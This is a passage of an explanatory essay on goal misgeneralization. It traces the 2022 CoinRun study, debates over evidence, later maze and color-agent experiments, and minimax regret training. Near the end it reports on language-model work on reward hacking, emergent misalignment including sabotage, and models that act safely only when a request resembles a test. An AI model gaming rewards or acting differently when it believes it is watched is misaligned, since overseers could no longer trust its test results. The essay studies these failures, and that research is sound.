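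No named researcher is known to have attacked the ICML paper on either ground, and Hubinger helped with the experiments. Both objections are partly reconstructed from how people defined the problem before or after the paper appeared.

The disagreement between Shah and Hubinger is better documented. Shah preferred to divide alignment into two tasks, getting the desired behavior in training and making sure that the model never behaves catastrophically on any input. Under this division, an inner search with the wrong objective is one of several ways to fail at the second task, and the CoinRun result is a central example of failing at it. If the problem is instead the inner search itself, as in the 2019 report, the CoinRun agent illustrates a related problem. Shah admitted that his preference was not independent evidence for this division, because the team had drawn it partly from his own talks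 and comments.

Which view is more useful depends on whether future systems could do serious damage by competently following learned rules, or only by searching for plans. Researchers cannot tell from the games, because the agents in them could do no damage either way.

### Steinhardt on thought experiments

In January 2022, the month of the ICML deadline, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began a series of essays about what should count as evidence in AI safety. *More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes two approaches. The Engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems that are already serious, or are minor but likely to get worse. The Philosophy approach involves reasoning about very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones. Steinhardt writes that the median machine learning researcher has "~0%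 sympathy for Philosophy". This is one person's impression, but he had been in the field since 2011 and wrote it without referring to the goal misgeneralization paper.

The CoinRun experiment fits the Engineering approach well, since it shows a small failure in an existing system that might become serious in a more capable one. But Steinhardt's contrast suggests why some alignment researchers might not be impressed. He writes that people on the Philosophy side may regard ordinary robustness problems as temporary, because training on more data will fix them. They worry more about situations for which humans cannot provide data even in principle. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, so someone with this view could count CoinRun as a temporary problem.

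In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt argues that most of his colleagues underrate thought experiments. People usually predict the failures of future AI by comparing it with today's systems or with humans. He thinks they should use thought experiments as well, because systems can acquire new abilities as they grow, which makes existing trends a poor guide. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in 57 layers. It would have done nothing at 56 layers, but at 57 it would have killed everyone nearby if left unattended.

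He applies this to deceptive alignment, which seemed crazy to him when he first heard the argument. He attributed that reaction to the fact that systems at the time lacked the abilities the scenario requires, such as long-term planning and an understanding of the training process. He stopped giving that objection much weight because these abilities are useful for many tasks, so he expected that they could appear later. He still thought the scenario was unlikely to unfold exactly as described. Similarly, he thought the 2019 report on learned optimization deserved more attention, though he did not expect its predictions to come true in detail.

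In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), Steinhardt weights each kind of comparison by how much he relies on it. He gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. He thinks reversing the ratio between current machine learning and thought experiments would also be defensible, but he rejects ratios as extreme as 5 to 1 in either direction, which many people seem to use implicitly. One reader found such weights unhelpful without a specific question, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some ways and not in others.

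These rough weights help explain why people judged the experiments so differently. Someone who gives thought experiments a fifth of the weight they give current systems will find little in the 2019 report to act on, and may see the CoinRun agent as the first evidence that counts. Someone who reverses that ratio will already have found the report's argument convincing, so the agent adds little for them.

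Steinhardt disagrees with the Philosophy side mainly about experiments. He believes that findings from simple systems often carry over to complex ones. Molecular biologists learned much about the genetics of complex organisms by studying bacteria and the viruses that infect them, although some of their contemporaries thought these were too simple to be useful. A reader replied that those biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they wanted to explain. Aliens who had only seen *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. The same objection applies to CoinRun, because nobody in 2022 could compare the agent with the advanced systems it was meant to help explain.

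Steinhardt also expects networks to generalize fairly sensibly when they are trained on varied data and perform well on it. He rated them about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behavior) to 10 (exactly what was intended). He thought a network has only a small set of plausible ways to generalize to a new situation, so a little extra information is often enough to select the right one. The 2% result fits this view fairly well, and if he is right, CoinRun is encouraging as well as worrying.

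### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, while ICML was reviewing its submissions, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Gates selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, so they are a good sample of the community that reviews for these conferences, although 38 were PhD students and not all of them would have been reviewers.

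Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so a submission that relied on the vocabulary of the Alignment Forum would have been unfamiliar to many of them. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Thirty of those who accepted it had never heard of AI alignment, so researchers who didn't know the term were not necessarily hostile to the ideas.

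More than 60% of the interviewees in reinforcement learning called the argument valid at some point, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision and language processing. Reviewers of a paper on game-playing agents may therefore have been more receptive than average. But the argument Gates presented was about the difficulty of translating human values into a formula, not about goal misgeneralization. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people. Someone could accept this argument and still doubt that an agent with a correct reward would learn the wrong goal.

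One common objection was that developers would catch any problems by testing AI systems before release. The CoinRun experiment partly answers this, because the agent would have passed any number of tests on ordinary levels.

Gates also asked 55 of the interviewees whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. One reason others gave for declining was that they would first need to see examples of the risks in current systems. This is the most direct testimony that experiments could persuade people whom arguments had not. But it is about what would lead researchers to work on alignment, and a reviewer can accept a paper on a subject without wanting to work on it.

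Gates did not ask every interviewee the same questions and was more likely to skip the one about working on alignment when an interviewee had rejected the arguments. One person classified most of the answers, with occasional corrections from Gates, and nobody checked the classification systematically. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

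Larger surveys also found widespread concern. A strong majority of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. These figures make it unlikely that conference reviewers dismissed the whole subject, but researchers can share a concern and still dislike particular arguments for it.

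### What conference authors preferred to read

Gates warned in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that arguments that convince effective altruists may not work on people with different values. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI a major risk.) Gates and Burns (2022) compared such arguments in a small follow-up study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They had about 28 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences go through eight introductions to AI safety and rate, from 1 to 7, how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

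The participants liked Steinhardt's essays best, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language processing researcher. They least liked an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with deep learning and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. In written comments, some complained about philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. The participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, preferred "realistic" to "speculative" material, and asked for empirical evidence. ICML reportedly used the word "speculative" a few months later, when it rejected the position paper by Ngo and his co-authors.

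This seems to support the view that experiments made the difference, but researchers who complained about philosophy gave their highest ratings to Steinhardt's essays, which contain no new experiments and argue that machine learning undervalues philosophy. The essays defend thought experiments, and the part that the participants read included his discussion of deceptive alignment. His background as a machine learning researcher may have helped, as may his caution and his use of examples they knew.

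The researchers may also have liked the essays because the claims in them were so modest. On the LessWrong copy of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment. Others noted that the study measured how much people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. An article on a different subject could therefore have been rated highest. Similarly, a reviewer might have liked the goal misgeneralization paper because its central claim was modest, without becoming any more worried about advanced AI.

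Small differences in the ranking mean little. When participants rated how much they liked the material, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. The calculation treated the ratings as independent, although the same people rated both. All participants also received the material in the same order, so having recently read Steinhardt may have affected how they judged Carlsmith. They also knew that Gates, whose talk ranked near the top, was running the study and had not yet paid them.

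They could also see who had written each piece. One reader suspected that people call an argument insightful if it comes from someone they respect, and speculative or philosophical if it comes from a stranger. He proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the time or money to test it. Double-blind review at ICML reduces this effect somewhat, but a paper's vocabulary and references can still reveal which community its authors come from.

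## What later experiments made of the definition

The goal misgeneralization paper came with code and trained agents, which other researchers soon used. In 2023, three groups examined what such agents pursue, and none found a single proxy goal like "move right" or "go to the corner."

### Signals for the cheese inside the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the fifteen maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). In the agent's training mazes, the cheese always lay within a five-by-five block of squares in the upper right. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and recorded 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the upper-right corner diverge, so the agent has to choose between them.

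The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances helped to predict when it would: from the cheese to the corner, from the cheese to the deciding square in a straight line, and from the cheese to that square along the path. A statistical model using them was right 82.4% of the time, making over a third fewer errors than always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path, so the agent was apparently drawn to cheese that was close on the screen, even when there was a wall in between.

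About halfway through the network, the activity is divided into 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven in which the high numbers follow the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly by marking where the cheese is.

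The researchers could also steer the agent by raising a single number out of 32,768, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They scored this control by the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

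In another test, researchers recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activity. Subtracting that difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese edit and adding the corner edit at the same time produced both effects. This looks more like two separate attractions than one goal that varies in strength.

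The study contradicts the idea that the agent pursues a single proxy goal, but it supports the idea that something inside the network corresponds to a goal. The channels the researchers identified correspond to the intended goal, the cheese, rather than the proxy, the corner. The agent had learned to locate the cheese and act on its location, but often went to the corner anyway. The paper has no known conference version.

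### Color, shape and the random seed

In the original color-or-shape experiment, an agent trained on a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) started from the same code and found that the game's shrinking of each image before the agent received it made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for color may therefore have come from agents that could not see the line.

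They built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors, which cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes. They could then train more than 1,000 agents, including 100 in each main experiment that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Competence was easy to check because a trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement.

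Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. All the agents were trained with the same procedure, so the difference in their preferences came from the random seed.

They attribute this to how a screen encodes color. A computer image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by watching only the red channel or only the green one. An agent that watches red cannot see a green line well, so it goes to the gem. An agent that watches green sees both objects and may prefer the one with the familiar shape. On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. This is good evidence for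 the explanation, but it doesn't rule out others.

Of 512 agents trained on a white line, a few behaved unlike any of the others. One highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random when choosing between lines that each appeared in only one color channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek presented the work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on tracing the causes of model behavior. They confirmed that the failure occurs, but their results undermine the human description of it as a preference for color over shape. The agent's behavior is closer to looking for brightness in one color channel, and retraining can change which channel. They acknowledge that their small mazes may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything more meaningful.

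Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, reached a similar conclusion at another NeurIPS workshop that year. In their environment, the experimenters could explicitly tell the agent about some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions, a description that also fits the nearby cheese in the maze.

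### From one proxy to a ranking of objects

If agents pursue mixtures, those mixtures may have some order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in small mazes. Some agents had the same goal object throughout training, and others switched to a second one halfway through. The researchers then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing each pair in a maze and recording which object each agent reached first.

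Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond, and a diamond to a cross. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This is better evidence of goal-directed behavior than a video of one agent running past one coin, because the predictions would fail for an agent without stable preferences.

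The order depended on the agent's whole history. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of its features' values. In a simplified form of their model, training raises the value v of the current goal object to a target T and divides the increase equally among its features.

For example, let T be 2 and let every feature start at 0. After training on a red cross, red and cross are each worth 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object is already worth 1 because it is red. Training splits the 1 still needed to reach T between red and ring, so red ends at 1.5, cross stays at 1 and ring gets only 0.5. Given a black cross and a black ring, with black worth 0, the agent should choose the cross about 62% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded rings. An agent that had trained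 only on the red ring would value ring at 1.

The full model also allows some features to be more noticeable than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage and could then predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect.

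Brown and Young found that their agents mostly generalized by shape, the opposite of the preference in the 2022 maze. They connect this to known tendencies of the type of network they used, but work by Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggests that image details and seeds may matter too. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed and relied on the large number of combinations to even out chance effects.

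In the later experiments, the 2022 idea of competent pursuit of the wrong goal remains, but as one case of a broader problem called goal generalization. The problem is to predict from an agent's training what it will pursue in new surroundings, whether or not its designers wanted that result. Hubinger had the same aim in 2019.

### Training against the worst case

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had worked well, but the experimenters already knew which proxy to correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including David Krueger, tried to automatically find levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The paper appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025.

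Their method relies on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible score. For a policy π in a level θ, with V the expected total reward under the intended objective, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and reaching the cheese earns 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while a perfect agent averages 1. Ordinary training maximizes the average, and a difference of 0.01 may be too small for it to correct. But the corner-seeking agent has a regret of 1 in every maze where the cheese is away from the corner and 0 in the rest.

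Minimax regret training uses this difference. A second process, the adversary, chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where the agent gets no reward as a result. The adversary needs no description of the proxy. An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest scores would be simpler, but it could pick mazes where walls cut off the cheese. No agent can score in those mazes, so the agent would learn nothing from them, and their regret is zero.

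Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this difference. They call a level distinguishing if an optimal policy for the proxy can score more than some amount C below the best possible score on the intended objective. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the intended objective.

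The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax regret solution also scores within ε of the best possible after deployment, however the mix of levels changes. This holds because, in the main setting, the policy can recognize which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret. A policy within ε of that one has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the adversary always finds the worst ones.

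Real adversaries don't, so the researchers tested two methods in three small grid worlds. The first method keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The second also randomly changes those levels to produce similar ones. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary training on a fixed random mix of levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

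| Grid world | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share at which ordinary training generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the upper left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The earlier 2% result came from CoinRun, and these thresholds show that an agent in another game can need several times that share of corrective levels.

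In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. Given the exact regret, the second method was robust in all three worlds even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. That version is partly a thought experiment, because the researchers calculated the best possible score with a program written for each game, and nobody has such a program for a complicated task.

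When the best possible score in a level is unknown, the adversary has to estimate it from the highest score an agent has ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely do well by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered. The second method did worse there than ordinary training. Both methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary seldom came across one. If the original mix had none, the second method could succeed only if its random changes could create them.

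The approach also assumes that designers can train on the rare levels and that the reward is correct there. Both conditions are easy to meet for cheese in a maze. But when a system handles unusual legal or medical cases, often nobody has worked out the right answer for the rare situations.

### Other ways to prevent or detect the failure

Some proposals address the ambiguity with more information. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, proposes learning several reward functions that could explain the training data instead of committing to one. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model's feedback during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also describe work by Trinh and others on agents that notice when a situation is unfamiliar and accept a penalty to ask an expert. Asking an expert could help when training contains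 no distinguishing levels, a case in which an adversary that cannot create them fails.

Another approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a list of simple checks that lead to an action. The agent trained in a small game where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed, before any test, that the agent had not learned to look for the target. In levels with the target and lava elsewhere, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but by the 2022 definition it is a capability generalization failure, because an agent that gets stuck has lost its competence.

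Planning agents further complicate the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set themselves targets and then try to reach them. Such an agent can choose a bad target, which resembles goal misgeneralization, or fail to reach a good one, which resembles a capability failure. An agent that misjudges which targets it can reach may make both mistakes, so teaching it to judge better reduces both.

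### What counts as a low reward

The 2022 definition requires a low reward in the new environment but sets no threshold. This hardly matters for the CoinRun agent, but the definition may or may not apply to the maze agent that found the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, depending on the threshold chosen.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the definition "semi-formal" for this reason. They also object to measuring performance only against the best possible policy, as regret does, because a policy that falls short of the best can still be useful. They propose comparing the agent's performance with two other values. The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, such as a city in the building game Minecraft after random blocks have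 replaced everything. An agent that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline. Performance becomes catastrophic as it approaches the orthogonal value.

By this standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm, because the coin would also have stayed in place if nobody had deployed the agent.

Theorists have also replaced the comparison between agents and devices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) starts with two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but call for very different behavior in some other situation. If training can produce any capable agent that does well on the training data, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. This generalizes the CoinRun argument. Like the theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it assumes both goals at the outset, so it doesn't need to infer a goal from behavior. It also leaves out inductive bias,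 so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely.

### The term in research on language models

Even in 2022, game agents with one reward and one test were a simple case. Developers train language models in several stages, none of which contains the whole intended objective. Shah and colleagues had already applied the concept to such models. Their forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reduces it to a goal, in any learning system, that correlated with the intended one in training but diverges from it in some later situation. This version needs neither a reward nor the agent and device mixtures, which makes it easy to apply to a chatbot but hard to calculate.

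Some later work keeps the central contrast. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes agents that retain their capabilities out of distribution but pursue the wrong objective. Other writers have widened the term:

- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model that draws "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. It gives the coin as an example, but the description would also cover a plain loss of competence.
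- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.
- ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* has a category for models that pursue a proxy by exploiting the training signal, which Langosco and colleagues would have called reward misspecification.

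*AI Deception* (2025) replaces the behavioral definition with an internal one. It describes a system that adopts the proxy as a persistent, independent goal, like a student who comes to want an A+ for its own sake and cheats on the final exam to get it. It cites the ICML paper in support and restores much of what that paper had left out, including the link to deceptive alignment. But the best study of the internals of one of the 2022 agents found attractions that depended on how near the agent was to the cheese, not one persistent goal.

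### Emergent misalignment and reward hacking

The closest counterpart in recent language model research is emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when a language model they had trained further on examples of insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Nature* published their paper on the discovery in January 2026.

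Emergent misalignment resembles the CoinRun result. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the training examples, just as "get the coin" and "run right" both fit the training levels, and the model can remain capable while following the broader rule. But the CoinRun agent had a correct reward. Betley and colleagues trained their model on examples that were bad in themselves, so the training data didn't express an intended objective that the model could later abandon. Counting emergent misalignment as goal misgeneralization therefore means dropping the requirement that the reward be correct.

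Two papers at ICLR 2026 investigated why models learn the broader rule and how to reverse this. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared a model's internal representations of general and narrow misalignment. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances, which makes it easier to learn. They present this as a case study in inductive bias, which Langosco and colleagues had expected to determine which goal an agent learns but could not explain.

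The other paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026), found a pattern of internal activity for a "toxic persona" that most strongly controls the behavior. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model. The 2025 preprint reports that emergent misalignment also arises in reinforcement learning, which is closer to the original setting. Like the cheese channels, the persona feature lets researchers change what a network does without retraining it, though this feature is tied to the unwanted behavior.

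IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment, presented at ICML, that more closely resembles the proxy games. The researchers gave language models harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely when a request resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled ordinary use. Writing style served as the proxy, much like the coin's position. But the researchers had deliberately built a loophole into the training, so the experiment combines a flawed reward with a misleading cue, which the 2022 paper had kept separate.

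Reinforcement learning on flawed rewards does not always make a model broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 forum post, describes models trained in environments where they could cheat to get a high score. The models cheated often but did not become broadly misaligned. An earlier study at Anthropic had found strong and consistent misalignment, including sabotage, after models learned to cheat. When a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated that study with open models, it found consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, according to the post's summary of earlier work.

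The forum researchers suggest that their models may have learned either to seek apparent success, a goal that would carry over to many tasks, or to use tricks that work only on tasks like those in training. The 2022 definition was meant to distinguish these possibilities, but it relies on a calculation that Langosco and colleagues already considered impractical for large environments. Applying it to a language model would first require a list of the goals the model might have.
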